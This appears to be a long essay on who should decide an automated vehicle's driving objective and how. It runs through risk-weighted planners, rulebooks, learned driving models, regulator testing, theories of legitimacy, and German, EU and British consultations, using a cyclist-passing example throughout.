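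If only these two terms count, the car never waits. It makes the Wide pass when w₂ is more than a third of w₁, and the Close pass when w₂ is less than that. Reducing inequality would be a bad principle on its own, because the car would then reject the Wide pass in favour of a manoeuvre that gave all three people a risk of 10.

The third term measures the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely. The researchers call this priority for the worst-off, a name that would also fit the view of the man who would protect the person most at risk, though the two can give opposite answers. Suppose the harm would be 0.9 in a head-on crash, 0.6 for a cyclist struck during a Close pass, and at most 0.5 in any collision while waiting. The man ranks the Wide pass first, because nobody's risk is above 3. The planner's third term ranks it last, because it makes a head-on crash possible. If a citizens'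 panel voted for "priority for the worst-off", the engineer couldn't tell from the vote which of these to build.

The responsibility term reduces the weight given to people who cause the danger. The planner works out where each road user could legally go, and treats someone as responsible for a collision outside that area. It also assigns a little responsibility to everyone in a motor vehicle, because heavy vehicles create more danger on the road. Geisslinger and colleagues think this is fair and would discourage pedestrians from relying on the car to stop when they step into the road. They admit that the software can't distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who is fleeing danger.

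They also want the car never to gain by endangering a responsible person, but their printed formula doesn't guarantee this. It divides the total risk by the number of road users, but not the responsibility discount. In a scene with four people, the risk to someone 30% responsible would have a weight of 0.25 − 0.30 = −0.05 across these two terms, so raising that risk would lower their combined value. Dividing the discount by four as well fixes the problem.

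The researchers compared their planner with a selfish one, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one that ignored risk. They ran all three in 2,000 simulated scenarios, with equal weights on the principles, and looked at the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. The car's own risk was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, but the ethical planner put much less risk on others, especially pedestrians and cyclists. The simulated crashes gave weaker support, because total harm to people outside the car was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. The researchers attribute this to the small number of crashes and an imperfect risk model. They left responsibility out of the test because the simulated traffic didn't react to the car. The results are decent evidence that the weights change how a planner distributes estimated risk, but not that they prevent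 injuries.

Tolksdorf and colleagues object that this planner estimates risk only from the automated vehicle's perspective. They are right that a driver with the car in her blind spot can't predict its movements as well as the car can predict hers. They also say the planner ignores differences in how badly a collision would hurt each party. That seems mistaken, because its harm model accounts for mass and protection.

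### Ranking people's claims

*Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) proposes Ethical Valence Theory, in which everyone on the road has a claim on how the car treats them. The worse a person's injuries would be, the stronger their claim. Each person also has a valence, a rank that reflects how acceptable society would find it to protect them first. A rule called a "moral profile" combines the claims and ranks.

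Evans and colleagues give two example profiles. Risk-averse altruism protects the highest-ranked person unless the passengers' risk is severe. Threshold egoism protects the passengers unless a higher-ranked person's risk is severe. A risk counts as severe when the collision would change someone's speed by more than a set amount, about 25 km/h for a pedestrian and 28 km/h for a frontal crash between vehicles.

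In one worked case, a car can't stop and must hit an oncoming car, a young pedestrian or a wall. The pedestrian ranks first, the people in the oncoming car second and the automated vehicle's passengers third.

| Speed | Risk-averse altruism | Threshold egoism |
|---|---|---|
| 54 km/h | Hits the pedestrian | Hits the wall |
| 27 km/h | Hits the wall | Hits the pedestrian |

At the higher speed, every option counts as severe, so the altruistic profile protects the passengers and the egoistic one protects the pedestrian. Few people who chose an "altruistic" setting would expect the car to run over a child at 54 km/h. At the lower speed, hitting the pedestrian or the wall no longer counts as severe, and the two profiles swap. They swap because each profile minimises one side's harm until that harm reaches a threshold, then minimises only the other side's. Evans and colleagues note that many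 other compromises are possible, including minimising harm to both sides.

Public opinion could set the ranks. The example's preference for young people comes from the Moral Machine, and countries could use their own surveys. Germany's ethics commission opposes distinctions based on personal features, and following it would leave only broad categories such as cyclist and pedestrian. Where the law allows age to count, a survey has to be clear about why age matters. Old people might rank lower because respondents care less about saving them, but they might also have stronger claims because a crash would injure them more.

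Ranks can have bad side effects too. Evans and colleagues discuss a case from the engineer Noah Goodall, in which a car must hit one of two motorcyclists and only one is wearing a helmet. Hitting the rider with the helmet does less harm but gives riders a reason not to wear helmets, while hitting the other looks like a punishment for not wearing one.

The car's action depends on the profile and the speed as well as the ranks. In the worked case, the profile and the speed determine whom the car hits, while the ranks stay the same. A government that asked the public about ranks but let carmakers choose the profile would leave the most important question open. The theory also applies only when every available action would harm someone or break a traffic rule. Waiting behind the cyclist involves no predicted collision and breaks no rule, so an ordinary planner would make that decision.

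### Weights or strict priorities

A rule-keeper might dislike weighted sums because a large enough saving in time can outweigh any breach of the rules. Strict priorities prevent this. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues describe a method they used at the self-driving company nuTonomy. Each rule scores how badly a path violates it, for example by the number of seconds spent above the speed limit. When the rules are fully ranked, the planner compares two paths on the most important rule and picks the one that violates it less, moving to the next rule only if they tie.

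The researchers used a planner to find a path past a stationary vehicle. When leaving enough clearance ranked above staying in lane, the path crossed the lane boundary. When they swapped the two rules, the path stayed in lane and went closer to the vehicle. These are essentially the Wide and Close passes, and a citizen could understand the choice without seeing any weights. But both versions ranked getting past the vehicle above either rule, so the planner could never choose to wait.

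Priorities also help the rule-keeper in the cyclist example, who had no way to choose between the two passes. If she puts traffic rules first and total harm second, the car waits if it can and otherwise makes the Close pass.

Strict priorities ignore proportion. If total harm ranks first, the software chooses the Close pass over Wait because its total harm is 5 rather than 6. It would make the same choice if the totals were 5.99 and 6, however many traffic rules the Close pass broke. Estimated risks almost never tie exactly, so the rules below total harm would rarely affect the choice. One solution is a threshold. The clearance rule, for example, gives a score of zero to every path that keeps a minimum distance, so many paths tie and the software uses the next rule to choose between them. Someone still has to set the minimum. Censi and colleagues suggest learning it from local driving data,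 but then local drivers' behavior would determine how much room the cyclist gets.

An order of priorities can also favour the company that writes it. In another experiment, a car travelling at 34 km/h detects two vehicles 12 metres ahead, moving slowly towards it, and can't stop in time. When every collision counts equally, it swerves and hits the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gives it more room to brake. When avoiding collisions that would be its fault ranks higher, it stays in its lane and hits the vehicle driving the wrong way. The second crash is harder, but the other driver is to blame, so a carmaker would have a financial reason to prefer it. Censi and colleagues rightly argue that regulation, after an informed public debate, should set the priorities for safety and liability, rather than engineers.

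A law could fix a few important priorities and leave the rest to manufacturers. Censi and colleagues proved that a carmaker can add missing priorities, merge rules of equal rank and put new rules at the bottom without reversing any strict preference in the original rulebook. Leaving the rest to manufacturers would save legislators a lot of work. nuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules, but the researchers estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200.

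A planner can still use weights to combine rules of equal rank. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) instead compares the largest violation of any such rule. The choice between these methods resembles the dispute between minimising total harm and protecting the person most at risk, except that it concerns rules rather than people.

The best arrangement is probably a few firm limits, with weights to settle small trade-offs proportionately within them. Geisslinger and colleagues' planner already works roughly like this, since it applies the maximum acceptable risk first and then compares costs. People can debate a limit without understanding the whole formula.

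### Systems that learn to drive from people

An end-to-end model has no readable weights for a legislature to set. Engineers usually start with imitation learning, adjusting the model until its paths resemble those of human drivers.

Lian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning is Not Enough*, point out that the quality of the human driving limits such a model. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) adds that matching recorded paths may not capture what safety requires in difficult scenes. For instance, a cyclist would notice if the car passed 30 centimetres closer than on the recorded path, but the two paths would match closely by most measures.

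Reinforcement learning, which trains a model with rewards, makes the values explicit again. Lian and colleagues train with imitation and rewards in parallel, and report that their system can correct some poor choices by expert drivers. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, use a form of reinforcement learning designed for safety, with particular attention to pedestrians and cyclists. According to *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026), these methods rely heavily on rewards that engineers design for driving, and training is often unstable. For a public decision, this reliance is partly an advantage, because engineers can put a, b and c into the reward. But even with the right reward, the model may not learn the intended behaviour.

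Other methods use preferences. In direct preference optimisation, engineers show the model two paths for the same scene, one marked as better, and adjust the model to make the better path more likely. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of such methods, observes that the question is often which of several feasible paths is most appropriate. This is the case when the car is behind the cyclist. The survey also warns that the results depend heavily on how well the comparisons reflect real human preferences.

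The comparisons often don't come from the public. *VL-DPO* (2026) generates them with a vision-language model, which interprets images and text. The tuned driving model scored about 12% higher than the original on a measure based on human ratings, and its predicted paths were about 10% closer to the reference paths. The researchers also describe it as more efficient than the "conservative" models they started with. That might be an improvement on an empty road, but waiting behind a cyclist is also conservative, and the public may want the car to do it. *DriveDPO* (2025) tunes a model to favour safer paths, but someone still has to decide whose safety counts and how much.

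*Improving While Deployed* trains a model to score paths using moments when a human took over from the software. These takeovers reflect judgements made during real driving, but only those of the person at the wheel. If supervising drivers often intervene because the car is stuck behind a bicycle, the model may learn to pass sooner.

A government could use the same techniques to put a public decision into a learned model. A citizens' panel could compare paths in a sample of recorded scenes, or engineers could apply an agreed formula to thousands of scenes and train the model on the results. *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* describes a method that doesn't need paired comparisons, so a panel might only have to mark each path as acceptable or unacceptable. The model could still misapply the panel's judgments in scenes unlike those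 the panel saw.

A separate safety layer gives firmer control. Censi and colleagues suggest letting a car learn local habits while fixed safety rules stay at the top of the rulebook, so that even deliberately misleading data can't override them. Waymo separately checks each path against traffic law for a similar purpose. But a layer that only rejects paths can't select a Wide pass if the model never proposes one.

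### Checking that the car follows the decision

When a planner uses an explicit formula, a regulator can start by reading the weights, but this isn't enough because the weights apply to estimated risks. In a weighted sum of risks, underestimating every cyclist's risk by half has the same effect as halving the weight on cyclists. Roff also notes that the calculations are often too complex to do exactly, and a planner that approximates them may not find the best action.

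The regulator therefore has to test behaviour as well, which is also the only option when the model has no readable weights. One way is to change the risks in a simulated scene and see when the car changes its mind. Suppose the public decision sets a at 1, b at 0.5 and c at 1. Wait then costs 8, the Close pass 8.5 and the Wide pass 9.5, so the car should wait. The tester runs two experiments:

- Raise the cyclist's risk under Wait, which starts at 2. This increases only the total, so the car should switch to the Close pass once the cyclist's risk exceeds 2.5.
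- Raise the occupant's risk under Wait, which starts at 4. This increases both the total and the highest individual risk, so the car should switch at about 4.33.

The two increases, 0.5 and 0.33, determine both ratios. Dividing the first by the second and subtracting 1 gives b/a = 0.5, and c/a is then 0.5 + 1 − 0.5 = 1. If the carmaker had set b at 0.25 instead, the car would switch at 2.25 and 4.2. Switching points like these could also result from the car misjudging the risks, but in either case the car wouldn't be doing what the public decided.

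A learned model might give different ratios in different scenes, so the regulator would need a large random sample of scenes and a tolerance for errors. If the car handled 300 such scenes without a breach, the regulator could be about 95% confident that it would breach the decision in fewer than 1% of similar scenes. But for a fleet that passes half a million cyclists a week, a 1% breach rate would still mean 5,000 breaches.

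Counting injuries on the road would be far too slow. A regulator would need about 240 million manoeuvres to distinguish, with reasonable confidence, the Close pass's 5 injuries per ten million manoeuvres from Wait's 6. The same fleet would take more than nine years to complete that many. The regulator could detect a difference within days from records of how much room each car left and whether it crossed the line.

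Those records could also include estimated risks. In their simulations, Tolksdorf and colleagues logged the risk from every road user's perspective, even when the planner used only the car's own perspective. If carmakers had to do the same, a regulator could see how much risk their cars posed to cyclists, even if the objective ignored it. The regulator would also have to repeat its tests after every software update that could affect driving, because the updated car may be running a different model from the one that passed.

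## What would make the choice of objective legitimate

Suppose a legislature decides that cars should make the Close pass, and a regulator's tests confirm that they do. A cyclist who thinks the rule is wrong faces a risk of 5 serious injuries per ten million manoeuvres, instead of 2 if cars waited. She may reasonably ask why she should accept a risk that other people chose for her. The legislature could answer that the rule is correct, or that most people wanted it. It could also claim procedural legitimacy, meaning that the way it made the decision gives even the rule's opponents a reason to accept it.

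A correct decision can lack legitimacy. An engineer working alone might pick the morally best weights, but a cyclist could still ask who authorized the engineer to do so. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) argues that people find it hard to accept even a right outcome as legitimate when the procedure is opaque. Popularity doesn't guarantee legitimacy either, because a majority could vote to put nearly all the danger on cyclists. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) point out in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* that even an unpopular law is legitimate in a democracy if the public took part in the process that produced it, for instance by electing the legislators.

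### Reasons that everyone could accept

Brändle and Schmidt (2021), in *Autonomous Driving and Public Reason*, apply the political philosopher John Rawls's idea of public reason to automated vehicles. Rawls thought a free society will always contain reasonable people whose moral and religious outlooks conflict. A government that defends a driving rule on purely utilitarian grounds therefore gives people who aren't utilitarians no reason to accept it. Under public reason, the government must argue from beliefs that all reasonable citizens share, even if their reasons for holding them differ. Rawls called this shared ground an overlapping consensus.

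Brändle and Schmidt offer a middle way between Himmelreich, who treats the car's objective as a political problem, and Keeling, who insists that the answer must also be morally sound. In their view, a rule's justification starts from moral commitments the public already shares, so the same argument supports the rule both morally and politically, without a separate round of public approval.

They defend this approach mainly on grounds of stability and political autonomy. If cars make the Close pass only because drivers outnumber cyclists, the rule will last only until the balance of power changes, which is a poor basis for designing a car. But people who see that a rule follows from their own sense of justice have a reason to keep it. Political autonomy matters because citizens govern themselves only if they can see the laws as ones they would have made after thinking them through.

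To find such a rule, Brändle and Schmidt use a method called full reflective equilibrium. In the cyclist example, researchers would first use surveys, sociology and existing law to find out which commitments people share. These might include a right to mobility and a principle that nobody may impose a serious health risk on someone else. The researchers would then collect everything else that bears on the question and look for conflicts. The right to mobility conflicts with the principle about risk, because every car journey puts somebody at risk. The researchers would then adjust the commitments, any of which can be revised, until they fit together. One version might let drivers impose small risks as long as these don't fall mainly on people who create little danger themselves. Finally, they would choose the most plausible of the resulting systems. Brändle and Schmidt mention that a car's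 speed and mass create the danger, which makes it unfair to burden mainly the cyclist. A system built around that reason would probably rule out the Close pass.

Other systems might look just as plausible, though. Each of the three people in the cyclist example has a reason that the other two can recognise. Public reason rules out arguments based on a dislike of cyclists or the teaching of a single religion, but it may not be enough to choose among the three manoeuvres. Waiting is probably the easiest to defend, because a government that chose it would not be imposing anyone's last choice.

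A society may also share too few commitments for the method to produce a precise rule. In that case, Brändle and Schmidt suggest holding automated vehicles to roughly the same rules as human drivers as a stopgap. They find this unsatisfying because rules written for people use ideas such as "anticipatory driving" that are hard to put into code, and because software could follow better rules than people can. If citizens couldn't even agree on what counts as a good human driver, regulators would have no standard for licensing the cars, and they accept that public reason could then lead to a ban. Public reason could also lead to a ban if nobody could make a learned model follow the shared values, although testing the car's behaviour reduces that worry.

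Philosophers also dispute the argument from autonomy. Neufeld (2022) connects political autonomy with public reason, holding that citizens are politically autonomous when they can accept the reasons that justify the laws and have authorised those laws together. Andersson, in *Autonomy, Community, and the Justification of Public Reason*, replies that in realistic circumstances this ideal will often count against public reason. For example, someone who would vote on her religious convictions may feel less like an author of the law if she has to leave them out. The argument from stability doesn't depend on this ideal and seems safer for a rule that engineers have to build into cars.

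### Treating everyone's claims fairly

In *A Matter of Principle?*, the philosophers Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling (2025) focus on the claims that different people can make on an AI system. They reject two popular standards for AI, that it should follow human intentions and that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. They think both give too little guidance when a system affects several parties. A car can't follow the intentions of both a hurried passenger and a nervous cyclist, and "harmless" gives no guidance when every manoeuvre puts somebody at risk. They also object that neither standard takes seriously the need to justify what the system does.

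*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) draws on Gabriel's earlier work to describe an alternative in which principles set out what users, developers and society may each claim from the system. The best principles would probably come from a fair process of social deliberation and have people's active endorsement, and they could vary with local customs. For an automated vehicle, the passenger's claim to a quick trip and a cyclist's claim to safety would both count, and paying for the ride would not automatically give the passenger priority.

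*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* explains Gabriel's 2020 suggestion that people could choose such principles from behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, without knowing their own position, so they couldn't favour themselves. In the cyclist example, suppose someone has an equal chance of being the cyclist, the occupant or the oncoming driver. If she wanted the lowest average risk, she would choose the Close pass. If she mainly wanted to avoid a very bad position, she would choose the Wide pass, where nobody's risk is above 3. The veil therefore doesn't settle whether to minimise total harm or protect the person most at risk, because people could still disagree about how cautious to be.

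The same source notes that the public can examine principles more easily than large datasets of individual choices. But according to *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, it isn't always obvious when a system is upholding a principle, or what it should do when two principles conflict. All three people could endorse "treat everyone's safety as equally important" and still want different manoeuvres. A fair process for cars therefore has to settle some concrete cases as well as general principles.

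People's claims may also differ in strength. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that builds on the philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness, argues that a procedure should respect claims in proportion to their strength, and its subtitle indicates that it is also about introducing randomness into automated decisions. Suppose a car chose between the two passes by a fair coin toss. The cyclist's risk would be 3, and the occupant and the oncoming driver would each face 1.5. Compared with the Wide pass, this would reduce the total from 7 to 6 without raising the highest individual risk, which would stay at 3. But the cyclist's own risk would rise from 1 to 3, the car would still break a traffic rule every time, and cyclists would find it harder to predict.

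### Testing a survey result against moral theories

Savulescu and colleagues agree with critics of the Moral Machine that policymakers shouldn't simply adopt the public's preferences. They also think it would be wrong to ignore them, because no moral theory is generally accepted and philosophers rely on intuitions too. Leaving the public out would risk replacing the tyranny of the majority with "the tyranny of the unusual few". Under their procedure, called collective reflective equilibrium, a public preference such as sparing the young over the old has to pass several stages before it influences policy.

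The procedure first checks whether the data are reliable. Researchers look for an unrepresentative sample, effects of wording, and gaps between what people say and what they do. Savulescu and colleagues think the preference for the young does well on all three. It hardly varied between demographic groups, and it was the same whether people saw pictures or written descriptions. Doctors also already consider age when allocating organs for transplant. Their assessment seems too generous, because they also say that a preference should survive irrelevant changes in presentation. When Bigman and Gray let people choose equal treatment, about 80% wanted cars to ignore age. Legislators can choose equal treatment too, so this result matters even if adding the option changes the question. By Savulescu and colleagues' standard, researchers should repeat the survey before relying on the preference.

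If the preference survives, the next stage is to see whether serious moral theories support it. Utilitarians would generally spare the young, who have more wellbeing ahead of them. Contractualists, who ask what people would choose from behind the veil of ignorance, would probably agree. If you might turn out to be either a 20-year-old with about 60 years left or a 60-year-old with about 20, it makes sense to want the 20-year-old saved. A Kantian who holds that everyone has equal dignity would refuse to count age, as Germany's ethics commission did.

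A two-to-one majority among the theories may be weaker support than it looks, because the two that agree may not be independent. Savulescu and colleagues cite research in which people's choices behind the veil of ignorance often closely matched utilitarian ones. If so, counting both theories partly counts the same support twice.

The theories also disagree about why age matters. In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, Savulescu (2025) considers a 35-year-old and a 50-year-old who would each live another 20 years if saved. A utilitarian has no reason to prefer either, yet the public strongly favoured the younger person in a survey about ventilators. Savulescu suggests that people may think the younger person deserves more life because she has had less. The bioethicist John Harris has argued that everyone is entitled to a "fair innings" of about 70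 years, so these two should have equal priority. Other philosophers think death is worst for people who have invested heavily in plans they haven't yet carried out. On that view, someone in her thirties might come before an infant. A planner that always favoured younger people would be consistent with some of these views and contradict others.

The last stages are deliberation and a democratic decision. Where possible, citizens' juries discuss the question, and their conclusions go to policymakers, ethicists, lawyers and technical experts. This group is supposed to look for a policy that fits the public's intuitions and principles, not their own. The proposal then goes through the ordinary democratic process.

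The procedure has no clear result for age. Savulescu and colleagues suggest that differences might count only when they are large. In one of their surveys, people tended to prefer a coin toss when two patients' life expectancies were close, such as 40 and 41 years. The researchers say they have no "ready recipe" for preferences that some theories support and others reject, though they suggest giving more weight to theories that reflect public opinion. Savulescu's later paper adds that it isn't clear when to revise a theory and when to revise an intuition.

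The method works better for ruling out preferences than for choosing an objective. All three theories reject sex as a reason for sparing someone, so the method excludes the survey preference for sparing women, however popular it is. In the cyclist's case, public dislike of bicycles could not justify the Close pass. But the method would not easily settle whether to prioritize total harm or the highest individual risk, because serious theories support both.

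### Authority from elected bodies and law

A legislator might give the cyclist the more familiar reply that she had the same vote as everyone else and can campaign to change the law. Elections already give governments the authority to tax people and set speed limits, so they could also authorise a rule for passing cyclists. In *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, Boeglin (2026) argues for a "law-first approach" to deciding how AI should behave. He says that earlier writers treated law mainly as a way to identify violations. Law used in that way can forbid a dangerous pass, but the planner still needs an objective to choose among the legal paths.

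But elections only authorise what the legislature decides. If a statute requires cars to pass cyclists "safely" and a carmaker sets a, b and c, the carmaker has made the choice that the voters' representatives left open. The carmaker also knows far more about the risks than the legislature does. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) uses the economic theory of principals and agents, which deals with people who act on others' behalf. It traces misalignment to problems with objectives, information and principals, meaning the people a system is supposed to serve. On this view, one must ask whether a car is aligned enough, for whom, and what is given up to align it, since a car might serve its owner perfectly and still fail everyone else on the road.

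Equal votes also don't give everyone equal protection. Children and foreign visitors ride bicycles but usually can't vote, and regular cyclists may lose every vote on the subject. That is a reason to combine elections with public reasons and firm limits on the risk to any one person.

### Which arguments for a public say hold up

All of these approaches give the public some role. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) ask whether the public needs one, or whether experts in ethics could set the rules. Reasonable people disagree about what matters and even about whether there is a correct answer, so nobody can prove which rule is right, and the legislature has no proof to show the cyclist. This leaves what Steingrüber and Baum call a "justificatory gap", which supporters of democracy hope to fill by giving affected people a say.

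One argument for public input is that people know what is good for them. Cyclists know things about close passes that ethicists may overlook, and experts may be biased against groups they don't belong to. But Steingrüber and Baum point out that people sometimes seem to vote against their own interests, so supporters have to show that taking part makes people better off. Knowing one's own interests also doesn't settle how to weigh them against a stranger's.

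Another argument is that large groups make better decisions. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, if voters judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group. If each voter has a 55% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 84% of the time with 101 voters and 99.9% of the time with 1,001. If each has a 45% chance, the majority of 1,001 voters will be wrong 99.9% of the time. Voters rarely judge independently, although weaker versions of the theorem allow for this. The theorem also applies to experts, so a panel of 11 ethicists who were each right 70% of the time would have a correct majority 92% of the time, more often than the 101 voters. The argument also assumes that the moral question has a correct answer, which supporters of democracy often say they doubt.

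Steingrüber and Baum consider an argument about coercion more promising. A car that refuses to exceed a speed limit doesn't order its rider to slow down. It simply makes her go slower, under a standard she may reject. To use this as an argument for democracy over expert rule, supporters have to establish four things:

- An AI system's rules can really coerce people.
- That coercion would be unjustified.
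- A democratic decision would justify it.
- Experts could not avoid or justify the coercion in some other way.

Steingrüber and Baum see problems with each of them. A rider who can easily switch to another car isn't coerced, just as a supermarket doesn't coerce its customers by selling only vegan food. Experts could therefore avoid coercion by ensuring that several differently designed systems are available. They might also justify a rule by maximising expected choiceworthiness, a method designed for moral uncertainty. And people who disagree deeply may agree only on a "lowest common denominator". For instance, all three people in the cyclist example could accept a ban on the Very close pass, since none of them thinks it better than the Close pass. But that leaves their main disagreement unresolved, and any rule that resolves it will again impose some people's values on others.

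These objections are fairly convincing for riders but not for the cyclist. If the market offers ten kinds of automated vehicle, a rider can choose the one she likes, but the cyclist has to share the road with all ten. Other people's choices put her body at risk and she can't opt out, though she isn't exactly coerced, since nobody restricts what she may do. Brändle and Schmidt base their case for political regulation on this kind of risk. An expert's calculation doesn't justify the risk to her either, unless she shares the credences behind it. The best argument for giving the public a say is therefore strongest for people outside the car, whom carmakers have the least commercial reason to consult.

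Collecting public judgements for training isn't in itself a democratic decision. According to MINT's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue that methods such as crowdsourcing and training on human feedback don't give controversial decisions enough political legitimacy. Steingrüber and Baum reply that these methods are techniques for putting values into a machine, and that the values could come from either experts or the public. They are right, but this also means that the legitimacy can't come from the training method.

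Steingrüber and Baum conclude that experts or the public alone may not be enough. They favour combining the two, with safeguards against a few identical systems dominating the market. For cars, a sensible division of work would have engineers estimate the risks, ethicists identify arguments and inconsistencies, and the public or its representatives settle the remaining trade-offs.

### The costs of taking part

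Himmelreich, who called the objective of an automated vehicle a political problem, opposes broad public participation in AI decisions. In *Against Democratizing AI* he argues that such participation doesn't answer a real demand for legitimacy, duplicates existing institutions, and uses resources in a way that leads to injustice. He adds that it creates moral blind spots of its own and is the wrong kind of response in theory and in practice.

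The point about duplication partly applies to driving. Legislatures, transport agencies and courts already regulate it, and a new citizens' body for every software decision would be wasteful. But most of the existing rules assume a human driver, and they don't specify how much extra total harm is acceptable to protect the person most at risk. Somebody has to decide that, and an elected legislature could ask a citizens' panel for advice without giving up its authority.

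Public input can also take a lot of time. The Pittsburgh food charity's project took a year and involved only 23 people. Long consultations also favour people with free time and organisations with paid staff. Suppose the town where most drivers preferred the Close pass and most non-drivers the Wide pass has 1,000 people, in the same proportions as before. The Wide pass would win a vote of the whole town by 550 to 450. If the government instead holds an open consultation, a well-organised drivers' association could capture the process without lying or breaking a rule. If it persuades 30% of drivers to respond and only 10% of non-drivers do, the Close pass wins by 125 to 95.

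A government can reduce this problem by choosing participants at random, paying them and covering their childcare, and can reduce the burden by consulting the public on a few important trade-offs rather than hundreds of manoeuvres. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, identify eight sceptical arguments that they consider initially plausible but mistaken. Himmelreich's objections show that more participation isn't always better, but they are weaker against a small, well-run panel advising a legislature than against open consultations on everything.

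### Choosing how to choose

Any procedure needs rules about who takes part and how they decide, and the cyclist may reject those rules too. A government could hold a vote on them, but it would then need rules for that vote. Steingrüber and Baum call this a bootstrapping problem. They argue that a procedure can't justify its result if nothing justifies the procedure. Even basic democratic rules, such as giving everyone an equal vote, rest on moral assumptions that some people might reasonably reject.

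No procedure can avoid this problem completely, but it is less serious in practice than it sounds. Expert rule has it too, because somebody has to decide who counts as an expert. People can also cooperate without proving every premise. As in Brändle and Schmidt's method, they can start from commitments they already share, such as equal votes and the right to a hearing, and stay willing to revise them. A government will usually do better to work through an existing legislature with known faults than to invent an untested body. The cyclist then has a provisional reason to accept the rule, provided she has a realistic way to challenge both the rule and the procedure.

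### Five tests for a legitimate decision

These theories disagree about what makes a decision legitimate, but they support many of the same practical demands. A cyclist, a journalist or a court could use five of these demands to examine how a government or company set a car's objective.

| Test | What to ask in the cyclist example | Theory that most directly supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | Did cyclists, pedestrians and someone speaking for children have a say, as well as drivers and carmakers? | Fair treatment of claims |
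| Information | Did participants see the estimated risks, including the risk of a rear-end crash while waiting, and have time to think? | Collective reflective equilibrium |
| Published reasons | Can the cyclist read why the decision-makers chose this manoeuvre, in terms she could accept as relevant? | Public reason |
| Influence | Could participants' views have led to a different manoeuvre? | Democratic authorisation |
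| Revision | Can she challenge the rule, and can a legislature change it? | Democratic authorisation and public reason |

A decision can pass all five tests and still be wrong. An informed, representative panel might recommend the Close pass, publish good reasons and persuade a legislature that could have chosen otherwise. The cyclist could still believe the decision was a mistake, but she could no longer complain that nobody had considered her interests or explained the decision.

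Influence is probably the easiest test to fake, because a company can hold a thoughtful public discussion after its engineers have fixed the important weights. One safeguard is for the company to publish beforehand the options, how it will decide, and a promise to explain any departure from the participants' advice. A panel that may only compare the two passes can affect how much danger cyclists face, but not whether cars should pass them at all.

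Revising the objective can conflict with the stability that engineers and other road users need. Fixed review dates would help, with earlier reviews if new evidence substantially changes the risk estimates. If a better design halved the risk of rear-end crashes, the original case for the Close pass would disappear, and a legislature should not wait years to reconsider it. Software makes such changes easier, because an update can alter a whole fleet's behaviour much faster than a campaign can change human drivers' habits. An update can't undo an injury, so the cyclist also needs what *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* recommends for people whom an algorithm has treated unfairly: an explanation, a way to complain, a correction and, if necessary, compensation.

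## How governments have consulted experts and the public

Several governments have already had to settle parts of an automated vehicle's objective. Germany and the European Commission consulted panels of experts. Britain has spent eight years consulting lawyers, companies and road-user groups, and in 2026 it published the results of workshops with ordinary people. The British documents record both what people asked for and how ministers responded, so we can trace how much the consultation changed their decisions.

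### Expert commissions in Germany and Brussels

In 2016 Germany's transport ministry appointed an ethics commission chaired by Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge. Its members included philosophers, lawyers, engineers and people from the car industry. In 2017 the commission published 20 rules. One rule bars software from choosing between people in an unavoidable crash based on age, sex, or physical or mental condition. It also forbids trading off one victim against another, but allows general programming that reduces the number of people injured.

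Parliament wrote the central idea into the Road Traffic Act in 2021. The act requires a car's accident-avoidance system to put human life above other interests, such as property. If the system can't avoid endangering one person or another, it may not weigh them by personal characteristics.

German law therefore rejects the preference for sparing the young that visitors to the Moral Machine showed. But it matches the view of most people Bigman and Gray surveyed, who chose equal treatment when it was an option. Whether the experts overruled the public depends on which survey better measured what people think. Either way, the experts only advised, and elected politicians made the rule binding, so voters who object can vote against those politicians.

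The rule is little help in ordinary driving. None of the three manoeuvres in the cyclist example depends on anyone's age, and all three endanger people rather than property. A car could make the Close pass every time without valuing anyone differently because of a personal feature.

An expert group that gave the European Commission non-binding recommendations in 2020 came closer to addressing the cyclist's problem. Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the researchers behind the Moral Machine, chaired the group, but much of its safety advice concerned how cars distribute risk in everyday traffic. The group argued that no category of road user should face more danger from automated vehicles than from conventional driving. It also thought cars might behave differently around pedestrians and cyclists to make up for their vulnerability. The group doubted that regulators could prescribe what a car does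 in every unavoidable crash, but it would accept the car's behaviour if that behaviour followed from managing risk fairly the rest of the time. In Britain, groups representing cyclists, motorcyclists and horse riders were asking for much the same protection.

### Three candidate standards and no majority

In 2018 the British government asked two bodies that advise on law reform, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, to review the law on self-driving vehicles. In their joint report of 2022, the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission describe how they asked people to choose between three safety standards. An automated vehicle could be:

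- as safe as a competent and careful human driver;
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause an at-fault accident;
- safer, overall, than the average human driver.

Of 89 respondents, 24 chose "safer than average", 22 chose "competent and careful" and five chose the no-fault standard. The other 38 wanted to modify these standards or use something else. Under plurality voting, "safer than average", the least demanding standard, would have won with 27% support.

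Five AI, a developer, warned that a very high safety standard would keep the cars off the road and delay their benefits. Mobileye, which makes driving systems, thought it was realistic to beat the average accident rate, which its back-of-the-envelope estimate put at one accident per 50,000 hours of driving. Cycling UK wanted a much stricter test, under which a car should never drive in a way that would lose a learner points in a driving test.

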